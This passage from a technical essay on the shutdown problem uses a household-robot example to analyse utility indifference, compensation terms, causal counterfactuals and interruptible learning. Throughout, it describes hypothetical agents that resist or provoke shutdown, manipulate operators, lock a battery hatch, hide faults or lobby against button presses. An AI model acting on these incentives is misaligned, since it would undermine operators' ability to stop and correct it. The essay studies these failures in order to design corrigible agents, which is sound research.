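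For a permanent shutdown, the compensation is the running value minus the stopped value. If every penalty stays in force, this is 106 for the charged robot and 95 for the depleted one. With the exemption, it is 6 and −5. Compensation alone could therefore make both robots indifferent to shutdown, but the exemption is a useful backup. If a fault kept the compensation from being applied, the charged robot's running value would exceed its stopped value by 6 with the exemption and by 106 without it.

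Without the −5 penalty, the depleted robot would gain from being switched off. The exemption was supposed to spare the robot penalties for human decisions, but an exemption that never penalizes a shutdown can't make the robot indifferent to shutdown in every state.

Matching alone doesn't make the robot safe. *Human Control* proves that a utility-indifferent agent obeys the shutdown instructions it receives, but only under several assumptions. Whatever the agent does beforehand, it must still be able to shut down, and the human must still be willing to ask for shutdown when it is needed. Shutting down must leave the human no worse off than a neutral baseline. The agent must also give both instructions a nonzero probability under every policy, to avoid Armstrong's division-by-zero problem. Because the agent compares its actions by what they achieve if nobody presses the button, it may still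 gain from managing the news.

### Where the two values have to match

Making shutdown worth as much to the agent as continuing, at the moment when someone reaches for the switch, isn't enough, because the agent may still gain by avoiding that moment. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent that receives, for shutting down, the value it would otherwise have expected from that point on. The agent can also take a detour that avoids the point where shutdown is possible. It takes the detour if doing so is slightly better for it, and allows shutdown if the detour is slightly worse. In Carey's example, the agent has a one in ten chance of having a faulty reward function, and the small benefit of the detour is enough to leave the human with no strategy that has a positive expected result.

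A homeostatic robot could easily find such a benefit. Its radio receiver draws power, for example, and switching it off might save 0.1 in drive penalties. The robot would then expect 6.1 without the receiver and 6 with it, regardless of whether anyone planned to send a stop command. The designer could run the receiver from a separate battery, or penalise the robot by more than 0.1 for switching it off. Holtman recommends the second kind of remedy, making sure that pressing or disabling the button always uses up resources. In the factory simulation, a side effect that reduced car production by 1 per cent was enough to stop the agent from doing either.

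Carey also argues that if the match is exact, the agent is indifferent between the options, so its reward doesn't determine what it will do. It could defer to the human whenever there is a tie, but then it would have to defer whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of letting it act on its own. The problem is less serious for the household robot, because Theorem 4 leaves its ordinary preferences about cleaning and charging in place. Ties arise only between actions with the same running value, and a small penalty for interfering with the switch would break any tie between interfering with it and leaving it alone.

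### Pauses and modifications

The compensation is smaller for a pause than for a permanent shutdown, because the robot resumes afterward. Suppose the exemption covers the drive that a two-hour pause creates, and the charged robot has the same prospects after the pause as before it. With γ = 0.9 per hour, those prospects are worth 0.81 × 6 = 4.86 at the start of the pause, so the compensation is 1.14. For the depleted robot it is −0.95, since a pause postpones its losses. The fixed reward of 3.61 in the earlier reduction-form example compensated only for drive rewards, not for the work the robot would miss.

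Modification follows the same pattern. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, gives the general rule: to change an agent from reward $R_0$ and policy $\pi_0$ to reward $R_1$ and policy $\pi_1$, pay it

$$V(R_0 \mid \pi_0) - V(R_1 \mid \pi_1),$$

the old goal's expected value minus the new goal's. Each goal is measured by its own reward.

Suppose the operator raises the charged robot's set-point from 80 to 95 per cent. The robot will spend more time on its dock and do less cleaning, which reduces its expected task reward from 10 to 8. Its drive penalties rise from 4 to 6, not counting those the exemption cancels while it charges to the new level. The old goal was worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the new one is worth 8 − 6 = 2, so the compensation is 6 − 2 = 4. Lowering the set-point to 60 per cent might instead halve the drive penalties to 2 without changing the task reward, which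 would make the new goal worth 10 − 2 = 8.

| Change to the charged robot | Old goal's value | New goal's value | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-point raised to 95 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Set-point lowered to 60 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Permanent shutdown | 6 | 0 | 6 |

This removes the robot's reason to protect its old set-point, but only if the designer writes the possible change into its goal from the start. Otherwise the robot will keep judging a future at 60 per cent by its present set-point of 80. *Indifference utility functions* shows how to do this with a single utility function. If the operator requests the change and it goes through, the function scores that world by the new goal plus the compensation, and it scores all other worlds by the old goal. The robot then doesn't need to approve of the new set-point in advance.

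Armstrong proved in 2015 that an agent with this kind of compensation acts purely on its old goal before the change and purely on its new one afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Its expected total is the same just before and just after, so it has no reason to seek or avoid even a long series of changes. The proof requires bounded utilities, or at least an agent that can achieve only bounded amounts of utility. Homeostatic penalties meet this condition. With a set-point of 80, the drive can't exceed 80, and at γ = 0.9 the level-form penalties can't total more than 800. The designer would have to limit the task reward too.

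Subtracting the new goal's value also stops the agent from preparing for the change at the expense of its present job. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone with a wristband. If it maximises both rewards together, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. This earns it 0.99 per person on average, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. Once the compensation cancels the later gain, the second policy is best. Likewise, the household robot would have no reason to overcharge on Monday in preparation for a higher set-point on Tuesday. An operator who wanted the robot to prepare would have to ask for that separately.

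### Keeping the compensation up to date

The right compensation for shutdown changes whenever the agent's prospects do. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It now expects to gain much more by continuing to run, so if its compensation stays the same, it has a reason to prevent shutdown, whereas after a loss it would have a reason to cause it.

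An outdated stopped value can give the robot a stronger incentive to seek shutdown than no compensation would. Suppose the designer sets the stopped value at 6 while the battery is charged. When the battery runs down, the running value falls to −5, which is 11 below the stopped value. The robot would then give up to 3.3 to raise its chance of shutdown by 0.3, compared with 1.5 if the stopped value were 0. Updating the stopped value every midnight wouldn't solve this, because the robot could charge fully at 11 p.m. to secure a value of 6, then try to get itself switched off the next time its battery ran low.

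It is therefore safest to compute the compensation at the moment of the intervention, from the robot's current state. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with many decisions needs a separate compensation term for every partial history. Armstrong and O'Rourke define their compensation as a function of the history up to the change. Holtman's agent calculates the term when the button is pressed, as the value of continuing under the old reward minus the value of continuing under the new one. With this correction, the agent never lobbied, even when one act of lobbying could have moved the button press by five steps.

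Holtman also tested two versions that looked back one step, to just before the press. One used the conditional expectations from Soares and colleagues' formula. The simulated agent could often foresee the press with certainty, so "the expected value if nobody presses" depended on an event it considered impossible and was undefined. The simulator used 0 instead, and the agent lobbied to delay the press. The other version dropped the conditions but counted the agent's last action twice, once under each reward. If that action had produced nine petrol cars, worth 2 each under the old reward and −2 under the new one, the agent received an unearned bonus of 36. When its lobbying was powerful enough, it lobbied for an earlier press to collect the bonus sooner.

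The value of being stopped should match what the robot expects its future to be worth, even if that differs from the true value. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the designer should calculate with the agent's model of the world even when it is wrong. Suppose an engineer correctly works out that the charged robot's future is worth 6, but the robot overestimates it at 9. A stopped value of 6 leaves a gap of 3, so the robot would give up as much as 0.9 to lower its chance of shutdown by 0.3. An external controller can therefore record who stopped the robot, but it has to base the compensation on the robot's own estimates, which will change as the robot learns and are harder to check than a signature.

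Recalculation also creates a planning dilemma, according to an article on utility indifference on the reference site Arbital. If the agent plans with its current compensation, it will prefer that its future self not use a different figure. The charged robot, for instance, would prefer to keep its stopped value of 6 for the afternoon, when its battery will be low. If the agent takes future recalculations into account, it has no incentive to avoid a damaging shutdown. Suppose that carrying a tray of glasses down a ramp is worth 0.1 more than taking the lift, but that an emergency stop on the ramp would cause damage worth 50. Choosing the ramp raises the running value by 0.1 and lowers the stopped value by 50, so the compensation rises by 50.1. The robot therefore takes the ramp, because it gains 0.1 even if someone stops it.

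## Checking for incentives to cause, prevent or ignore interventions

Once being stopped is worth as much to the robot as continuing to run, it gains nothing by making a stop more or less likely. But it can still gain by influencing the situations in which its operator stops it, and it may skip preparations that matter only if a stop occurs. A reviewer has to check for both problems even if the compensation formula is correct.

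### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a coin toss. The agent's normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can either watch the toss or build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button is pressed, the compensation term gives the agent the average utility it expects when the button isn't pressed. If the agent only watches, that average is 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average is 10, and the agent also gets 10 after a press. It therefore builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

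This is called managing the news, a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used when criticising evidential decision theory. Roughly, that theory recommends whichever action would be the best news about how things will turn out.

Now suppose the household robot's charger is equally likely to work or to be broken, and that running is worth 10 to the robot when the charger works and 0 when it is broken. If the robot just does its work, its expected score is 5. But if it blocks the hallway whenever it finds the charger broken, so that its operator pauses it, it runs only when the charger works. The compensation for a pause is then 10, and the robot's expected score rises from 5 to 10, even though the charger breaks just as often and the robot does no extra cleaning.

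This doesn't contradict the proof that such an agent won't give up anything to change the probability of a press. If the operator already paused the robot on half of all days at random, the robot could gain 5 by moving those pauses to the days when the charger is broken, without changing how often it is paused.

The robot may lose no utility overall from the harm it does in provoking a pause. Suppose it always breaks a vase when it blocks the hallway, which lowers its utility by 50. If blocking the hallway always leads to a pause, the damage occurs only when the operator pauses the robot, and the compensation rises by 50 to cover it. If blocking leads to a pause only 80 per cent of the time, the robot sometimes breaks the vase and keeps running, and its expected score falls to 0, so it has a reason to prefer provocations that are certain to work. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that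 can't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment.

The reverse incentive arises if the operator tends to pause the robot after good news, because the robot can then raise its score by preventing those pauses. This is most dangerous when the designers have made a mistake in the utility function, because an outcome the agent rates very highly may alarm the people watching it. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent would then have an incentive to change those people's tendency to shut it down.

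A homeostatic agent has many opportunities to manage the news, because bad news often comes from its own internal variables. If the robot is equally likely to find its battery charged, with a running value of 6, or depleted, with a running value of −5, its expected value from carrying on is 0.5. It could raise that expected value to 6 by getting its operator to pause it whenever the battery is low.

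### Comparing each stop with the same situation

The problem comes from comparing a stop in one situation with an average over other situations. The obvious fix is to base the compensation on what would have happened in the same situation without the stop. If the charger is broken, running is worth 0, so a pause should also be worth 0.

| Compensation | Robot's behaviour | Score if charger works | Score if charger is broken | Expected score |
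|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over unpaused cases | Carries on | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Average over unpaused cases | Provokes a pause if charger is broken | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| State by state | Provokes a pause if charger is broken | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Armstrong's original construction already has this property, because it compares only worlds with the same history. But the history has to include everything the robot knows. If the robot inspects its charger but the result doesn't reach the controller that computes the compensation, the controller will keep using a value of 5, so the robot gains 5 from a pause if the charger is broken and loses 5 if the charger works.

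State-by-state compensation also requires some chance that the robot keeps running in each state. If blocking the hallway always gets the robot paused, there are no cases in which the charger is broken, the hallway is blocked and the robot keeps running. The average value over those cases is undefined because it is zero divided by zero, which is the failure that Armstrong's random event was meant to prevent.

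*Indifference utility functions* avoids this problem by comparing worlds where a press took effect with the rare worlds where a press failed. Both contain the broken charger and the blocked hallway, so the robot gains nothing by causing either.

In the rare worlds, though, people have tried to stop the agent and found it still running. *All the indifference designs*, a survey of these methods, notes that people may behave very differently after a failed press than when they never wanted to press the button. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) gives an extreme case in which people respond to a failed button by trying to bomb the AI. The AI's normal goal then favours a policy that prevents this, for instance by manipulating them. If the household robot's switch failed, its operator would probably pull out the battery, which gives the robot a reason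 to lock the battery hatch. The lock would make no difference on an ordinary day, but it would remove the operator's last resort when the switch failed.

This repair mostly solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch. If the calculation uses all of the agent's information, and the agent can't interfere with the calculation, the agent expects the same total just before and just after the switch. Holtman's simulation is consistent with this, since the agent running a car factory never lobbied once its compensation came from the current state. But a robot may be able to interfere. If the controller relies on the robot's own estimate of its future, a robot that could inflate that estimate from 6 to 9 before a pause would collect an extra 3. Even a perfect switch between goals also gives the robot no reason to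 prepare for a stop, repair the switch or tell the operator when to use it.

### Policy and causal counterfactuals

Armstrong and O'Rourke take a different approach, which is to make the agent's reward depend on an event it can't influence. For an event $X$, let $I_X^{\pi}(h)$ be the probability of $X$ given the history $h$, if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The event is unriggable if

$$I_X^{\pi}(h) = I_X^{\pi'}(h)$$

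for every history and every pair of policies. Tomorrow's weather is unriggable for a household robot. A press by an operator who reacts to the robot's behaviour is not.

The *policy counterfactual* replaces a riggable event with an unriggable one: whether the event would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy from the start. The agent infers the starting state $s$ from its history and then works out what the default policy $\pi_0$ would have led to:

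$$I_Y(h) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid h)\, P(X \mid s, \pi_0).$$

The agent cannot change the starting state or the default policy, so it has no reason to manipulate $Y$. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert example, the default policy is to check everybody's ID. The robot would lose a point for each check if it followed this policy, but it only has to work out what would happen if it did. Its reward for serving drinks depends on whether the customer would have received a wristband after a check, so it gains nothing by giving wristbands to teenagers.

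The household robot's default policy could be to stay on the dock. If the operator always pauses the robot when guests arrive, a docked robot would be paused too, so the reward switches to the stopped goal on those days. Blocking the hallway does not change the reward, because a docked robot never blocks the hallway. But if the robot floods the kitchen and the operator presses the switch, the reward still favours mopping, because the operator would not have paused a docked robot. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against this method when people need to control the agent in the actual world.

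Their *causal counterfactual* is meant for that purpose. Taylor's version uses a hidden three-sided die, which has a tiny chance of triggering a mechanism that blocks the button and an equal chance of triggering one that presses it automatically. Otherwise the die does nothing. The agent gets its normal utility only in worlds where the mechanism blocks the button, and its shutdown utility only in worlds where the mechanism presses it. All other worlds contribute no utility.

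The agent can see whether the button is pressed, but it can't see the die. Once the button is pressed, the only worlds that still count are those in which the mechanism pressed it, so the agent pursues its shutdown goal. Before a press, the agent has no reason to provoke or prevent one, because human effort makes no difference in the worlds that count. For the robot with the unreliable charger, the running goal is worth 5 on average whether or not the robot blocks the hallway.

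Armstrong and O'Rourke require the auxiliary events in such a method to be unriggable and statistically independent of the rewards attached to them. On any history, each auxiliary event must be no more likely than the real event it stands for, whatever the agent does. The agent must also never be able to rule out both auxiliary events, since it would then have no reward left to pursue. Letting the robot inspect the mechanism would break this last condition.

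*The best value indifference method so far* classes the causal counterfactual as one the agent's actions can't influence, unlike the "evidential" kind, which leads to managing the news. But ignoring nearly all of the probability gives the agent an incentive to prevent resistance after a failed press. According to Taylor, anyone with ordinary beliefs could also win bets against the agent, because it acts as though the button's movement had nothing to do with people's intentions. The agent will also tend to gather resources and put off important decisions until it learns which goal applies.

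*All the indifference designs* favours a third method, called translation, which starts from a default probability of a press and corrects for any change the agent makes. Suppose the default is 10 per cent and the robot does something that raises it to 40. A simple version subtracts the extra 0.3 from the weight on the stopped goal, whether or not the operator then pauses the robot. That weight is 0.7 instead of 1 if the operator pauses it, and −0.3 instead of 0 if not. The average is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.1, equal to the default. The survey acknowledges that this can produce unusual mixtures of rewards. Here, the paused robot would still put a weight of 0.3 on continuing its work, which gives it some reason to restart itself.

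### Disguising a failure as a human stop

The exemption can give a robot that is about to fail an incentive to get a human to shut it down. Suppose a worn battery gives the robot a 90 per cent chance of breaking down today, with a penalty of 100, and its future is worth 6 if it doesn't break down. The expected value of continuing to run is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 6 = −89.4. If the exemption sets the value of a human shutdown at 0, the robot gains 89.4 by getting someone to switch it off first. It could park where people trip over it until the operator shuts it down. The operator's command would be genuine and the controller's log would be accurate, so better evidence about who pressed the switch wouldn't prevent this.

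State-by-state compensation removes this incentive by making the stop worth −89.4 as well, but only if the calculation takes the worn battery into account. If it treats the robot as healthy, a stop is worth 6, and the robot gains 95.4 by hiding the fault and then provoking a shutdown. The safest design therefore has the controller read the battery's condition from a sensor the robot can't alter. A reviewer can also check whether human stops cluster just before failures the robot could have predicted.

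### Planning as though no stop will come

Soares and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that a utility-indifferent agent plans as though nobody will press its button, which is why the robot carried its tray of glasses down the ramp. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes an AI that coordinates a fleet of drones and would not give up anything in normal operation to make sure the drones could land safely before a shutdown.

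A homeostatic robot may fail to prepare its own body for a pause. Suppose its battery is at 15 per cent and the operator has announced a two-hour pause. The electronics use 10 percentage points an hour, so the battery will be flat before the pause ends. A utility-indifferent robot won't give up even 0.1 of its running value to charge before the pause.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show that this way of planning, which they call effective disbelief, can be useful when designers want it. Let $Z$ be an unriggable event. Give the agent a constant total reward $c$ if $Z$ happens and its usual total reward $R$ if it doesn't. Its expected reward is then

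$$c\,P(Z) + P(\text{not } Z)\;\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{not } Z].$$

The agent's choices affect only the last factor, so it picks the same policy as an agent that considers $Z$ impossible, whatever the value of $c$ (Theorem 13). This requires $c$ to replace the agent's total reward, including what it earned before the event. If a nightly shutdown at ten only stops further reward, the robot keeps what it has already earned and has a reason to hurry through its work before then. If the robot can influence the event, the theorem no longer applies and the value of $c$ matters.

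*Human Control* discusses a method called causal indifference that gives the agent a reason to prepare. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no request})] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{request})],$$

where $R^N$ is its normal reward, $R^S$ is its reward for shutting down properly, and "do" means that the calculation sets the request by assumption, so that it carries no news about what led to it. The approach is closely related to the causal counterfactual, but it makes the comparison in the agent's model and needs no hidden mechanism. The ramp adds 0.1 to the first term and takes 50 from the second, so the robot takes the lift. Blocking the hallway gains it nothing, because the calculation fixes whether a request arrives.

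The two terms don't need equal weight, since the robot would choose the lift as long as the shutdown term's weight was more than about 1 in 500. *Human Control* also shows that the method needs a weaker guarantee than utility indifference does. The method requires only that some obedient policy exists, whereas a utility-indifferent agent has to be able to obey no matter what it did beforehand.

### The stop mechanism and the operator's information

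An agent that is indifferent to whether its operator stops it has no incentive to help the operator decide well. *Human Control* calls a human vigilant if they request shutdown whenever they expect, given what they know, to be worse off letting the agent continue. Neither utility indifference nor causal indifference gives the agent an incentive to keep the human vigilant. Suppose a robot's brakes are wearing out and sending a report would add 0.05 to its drive penalties. The report could affect only the operator's decision about stopping the robot, and the robot is indifferent to that decision, so it doesn't send the report.

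The same goes for equipment that the robot needs only during a shutdown. A utility-indifferent robot won't use any resources to repair a sticky switch, but a causally indifferent robot will use some to stay able to carry out a shutdown request, because failing to stop lowers the second term of its objective.

Even an informed operator with a working switch may be unable to use it if the robot has made itself indispensable. *Human Control* addresses this problem with a neutral-baseline condition, which it calls caution. A robot that kept the only key to a medicine cupboard could fail this condition while obeying every command. Indifference gives the robot no reason either to take the key or to leave it with someone else.

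*Human Control* proposes an algorithm that maximises the agent's reward subject to obedience, caution and a vigilant human. But caution and vigilance both depend on the human's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could make the agent maximise it directly and would have much less need for a shutdown button. The paper suggests partial substitutes, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans.

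A more practical remedy is to give the household robot small direct rewards for accurate fault reports and for passing a daily test of the switch. Soares and colleagues' warning about offsetting one incentive with another, like putting a refrigerating element in a toaster, applies less here because an indifferent robot has no strong incentive for the reward to offset. If making a report loses the robot 0.05 in reward, a reward of 0.1 is enough. The daily test should be automatic, because a robot that scores its own reports could collect the reward without finding any faults.

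### Why indifference leads to bad bets

The bad bets are not just a flaw in particular formulas. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that any agent that is indifferent to an event in a certain sense must sometimes bet badly on it or have circular preferences. The proof uses two conditions:

- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
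- **Weak indifference:** if one action has higher expected utility than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers the first.

Under the second condition, the agent won't give up any utility to change the probability of the event. The original example is about a courier carrying bets between two countries at war, but the same numbers apply to a robot that may be paused. The operator rarely pauses the robot in the hall and usually pauses it in the kitchen. In either room, the robot can prepare for a pause or prepare to keep working, and the more sensible preparation reduces the robot's utility by an extra 0.1.

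| Action | Value if paused | Value if not paused | Chance of pause | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, prepare for a pause | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hall, prepare to work | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen, prepare to work | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Kitchen, prepare for a pause | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In the hall, the chance of a pause is the same whatever the robot prepares for, so by the first condition it prefers to prepare for work. By the second condition, it would rather prepare for work in the kitchen, since that is worth 0.1 more whether or not the operator pauses it. Once in the kitchen, it prefers to prepare for a pause, by the first condition. But preparing for a pause is worth 0.1 more in the hall than in the kitchen, again whether or not the operator pauses it, so the robot returns to the action it started with, having preferred each new action to the one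 before. The proof extends to any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

A utility-indifferent robot ignores the "paused" column, so it goes to the kitchen and prepares to work, which has an expected value of only 0.1. Giving both columns equal weight, as causal indifference can, doesn't help in this example, because the two actions worth 0.1 would each score 0.5 and the two worth 0.8 would each score 0.4.

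The paper applies the result to the agent that Soares and colleagues designed, using a bet about paperclips. If the agent's goal is to make paperclips, it will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely a press is. A household robot makes similar bets whenever it chooses between actions that are useful only if it keeps running and actions that are useful only if it stops.

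A stoppable agent is still possible under this result, but its designer has to give up at least one of the two conditions, and the paper recommends doing so in clear and limited ways. One commenter on the proof questions whether sane pure bets are desirable at all. They imagine an AI that can either raise human intelligence through careful studies or release a virus that does it sooner and also makes people love the AI. Nobody is likely to press the button in either case, so the first condition favours the virus. This is a good reason not to treat the condition as a requirement for safety, though a robot that ignores likely pauses still needs limits on what it can bet on them.

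### Whether seeking shutdown is dangerous

So far, an incentive to be stopped has counted as a fault. Soares and colleagues consider it potentially very dangerous, because an agent that has a strong incentive to be stopped but can't reach the shutdown button might intentionally cause harm to make people press it.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue for building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would keep the agent from its off button until it had done useful work, for instance by locking the button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code. If the agent learned to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off, so the button would work as a tripwire for a dangerous capability. Goldstein and Robinson also expect such an agent to have less reason to keep acquiring resources, because it can't do anything more once it has shut down,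 whereas an agent that has made a thousand paperclips may go on checking that it has really succeeded.

They consider two versions of the manipulation objection. An agent that manipulates people into stopping it might harm them, or it might get itself stopped so often that it is useless. They reply to both that designers can learn from the failure and build a better environment. If an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, people can turn it off and change its incentives before trying again. One option is to shut the agent down slowly, first cutting its computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone. Misbehaving would then be a less effective way for the agent to get shut down than doing its work.

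The reply is reasonable if the agent first provokes shutdown by showing a disturbing picture. It is less convincing for a robot that might tip a bookcase onto someone, because restarting with a better design won't undo the injury. Goldstein and Robinson say a decisive objection would have to show that effective environments are impossible to build. But a designer choosing between methods needs some evidence that such an environment exists for their robot, and the possibility of finding one is weak support for deploying the robot.

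Goldstein and Robinson also acknowledge that an agent seeking temporary shutdown might first set up defences to keep people from disabling it permanently while it is off, especially if it has another goal to return to. A depleted homeostatic robot that seeks a pause is in much the same position, since its survival penalties and its cleaning will both matter again when it restarts. They add that a shutdown-seeking agent might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. They accept that utility indifference avoids manipulation, but they think its precise balance of goals would be considerably harder to train than a reward for shutting down. Their point about training is a fair criticism of compensation schemes, which depend on estimates that are hard to check.

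*Revisiting the shutdown problem* rejects a blanket ban on causing shutdown requests, since stopping an agent may avert a catastrophe. It also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. For example, the author's dog would rather eat something unpleasant it has found, but drops it when told to. A request is also evidence that continuing may be harmful, so an agent that cares about people's preferences may favour shutdown after receiving one. The household robot's reward has no term for its operator's preferences, so its designer can't rely on this effect.

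The paper adds that removing an agent's interest in how long it runs can greatly reduce what it achieves. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in a gridworld to be neutral between longer and shorter episodes. In one example, pressing a button extends an episode from two steps to five and lets the agent reach more coins. Ordinary agents often learn to press it, but the neutral agents do so only about half the time, and their loss grows without limit as the number of coins behind the button increases. A robot with a matched stopped value avoids this particular loss because it is indifferent only to authorised stops and still has a reason to keep its battery charged so that it can work longer.

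The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because an agent can encourage a stop either by reporting a real fault to its operator or by creating trouble. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives a good reason to allow fault reports, while Soares and colleagues give a good reason to rule out creating trouble. For the household robot, a workable rule is to give a small fixed reward for accurate fault reports, whether or not they lead to a stop, and to penalize damage even when it leads to a stop. The compensation calculation has to exclude those penalties, or the compensation will cancel them out.

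## Keeping the exemption intact while the agent learns

The calculations so far assume the robot knows its reward rule and uses it to plan and to calculate the value of a stop. A robot that learns by trial and error has only its recorded experience to learn from. If its training program records stops badly, the robot can learn to avoid its operator even though the record contains no penalty for a stop.

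Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. The average reward for a trip falls to 0.5, which gives the robot more reason to stay inside and sort boxes. An exemption wouldn't help, because there are no penalties to cancel, and each shutdown still loses the robot the reward that would have followed.

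### Four ways to record a stop

Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next situation. When somebody stops the robot, there is no next situation in the usual sense, so the programmer has to decide what the target should be.

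Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads to a situation worth 6, with γ = 0.9. If nobody stops the robot, the target is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The table gives the target after a stop and the estimate the robot would settle on if its operator stopped it at random one time in ten. The last column repeats the calculation for a depleted robot whose next situation is worth −5, so its target without stops would be −4.5.

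| How the program records a stop | Target after a stop | Settled estimate, charged | Settled estimate, depleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending with the penalty | −100 | −5.14 | −14.05 |
| Ending worth zero | 0 | 4.86 | −4.05 |
| Deleted | None | 5.4 | −4.5 |
| Cut-off, with the estimated value filled in | 5.4 (depleted: −4.5) | 5.4 | −4.5 |

A program that uses the same code for the off switch and for a fall downstairs will record a shutdown as an ending and apply the penalty. If the program cancels the penalty but still records an ending, the charged robot learns to avoid being stopped and the depleted robot learns to seek it, as they would if they planned with a value of 0 for being stopped.

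Möhn saw a slight effect of this kind in an informal experiment with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. Möhn ended the episode, with a reward of 0, whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right. The cart's average position shifted left under two standard learning algorithms, from −0.06 to −0.12 with Sarsa(λ) and from −0.07 to −0.16 with Q-learning. The results varied too much over time for Möhn to draw a firm conclusion.

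Deleting the interrupted episodes looks harmless in the table only because the stops came at random. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example where the stops depend on the outcome. With γ = 0.9, one action is worth 0.45, and another averages 0.3 across its good and bad outcomes. If an interruption follows every bad outcome and the program deletes those episodes, only the good outcomes remain in the record. The second action then appears to be worth 0.6, so the agent switches to it and gets interrupted more often. The bias remains even if a few of the bad episodes escape deletion.

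This is another form of managing the news, because the program learns the same average over uninterrupted cases that Soares and colleagues' compensation term uses. For example, if the operator pauses the household robot whenever its charger turns out to be broken, the robot will learn that the charger always works.

### Treating a stop as a cut-off

The remaining option is to assume that the robot would have carried on, and to fill in its current estimate of what that was worth. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for simulations that restart after a fixed number of steps. Programmers often treat such a time limit as though the agent's world ended there. Pardo and colleagues use this target instead:

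$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment ended the episode,} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated value of the next situation. They recommend the second line for any early ending that the environment itself didn't cause, which would include a press of the operator's switch. A fall downstairs would still come under the first.

In one test by Pardo and colleagues, an agent on a small grid could reach a goal worth 50 or a goal worth 20, and each episode lasted at most three steps. An agent that counted the time limit as an ending always went to the nearer goal. When they used the estimated value of continuing instead, the agent learned to go to the goal with the larger reward. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot in stretches of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote*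 (2020) reports similar improvements for other simulated bodies. These results are only indirect evidence about human stops, because a time limit arrives whatever the agent does, so none of these agents could have learned to prevent it.

Filling in the value gives a learner roughly what the compensation term gives a planner. Combined with the exemption, the target for the household robot becomes

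$$y_t = r^{\text{task}}_t - (1-x_t)\,p_t + \gamma\,\bigl[1-(1-x_t)\,d_t\bigr]\,\hat v(s_{t+1}),$$

where $d_t = 1$ if the robot ceases to function at that step. After an authorised stop, $x_t = 1$ and the target is 5.4. After a fall, $x_t = 0$ and it is −100. If the logs suggest a 70 per cent chance that a person pulled out the battery, it is 0.7 × 5.4 − 0.3 × 100 = −26.2. The next situation has to be the one the robot was in when the stop came. If the program uses "switched off in a cupboard" instead, the filled-in value will be wrong.

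Scheduled stops need the same treatment. Pardo and colleagues also trained agents that could see how much time remained and counted the limit as an ending. The hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. If the household robot counts its ten o'clock shutdown as an ending, it has no reason to avoid being halfway down the stairs at ten.

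The method depends on the accuracy of the estimates it fills in, and stops can keep those estimates from improving. Suppose the operator always stops the robot at the study door. The robot never finds out what happens inside, so its estimate of the study's value stays at whatever its program first assigned. If that value is 20, every stop at the door produces a target of 18, and the robot learns to head for the study. Pardo and colleagues likewise say that their method needs reliable predictions, and therefore enough exploration. To correct the estimate, the operator could sometimes let the robot into the study under supervision, or the designer could have it practise there in simulation.

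Rescues cause a similar problem. If the operator always catches the robot at the top of the stairs, its record contains no falls, and training fills in the value at the cut-off as if the robot were about to go on cleaning. The robot needs to learn about falls some other way, most likely in simulation.

### Interruptions as imposed actions

In Orseau and Armstrong's own solution, an interruption doesn't end anything. It temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action with another, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff, and the agent learns as though it had chosen that action itself. The policy it actually follows is

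$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

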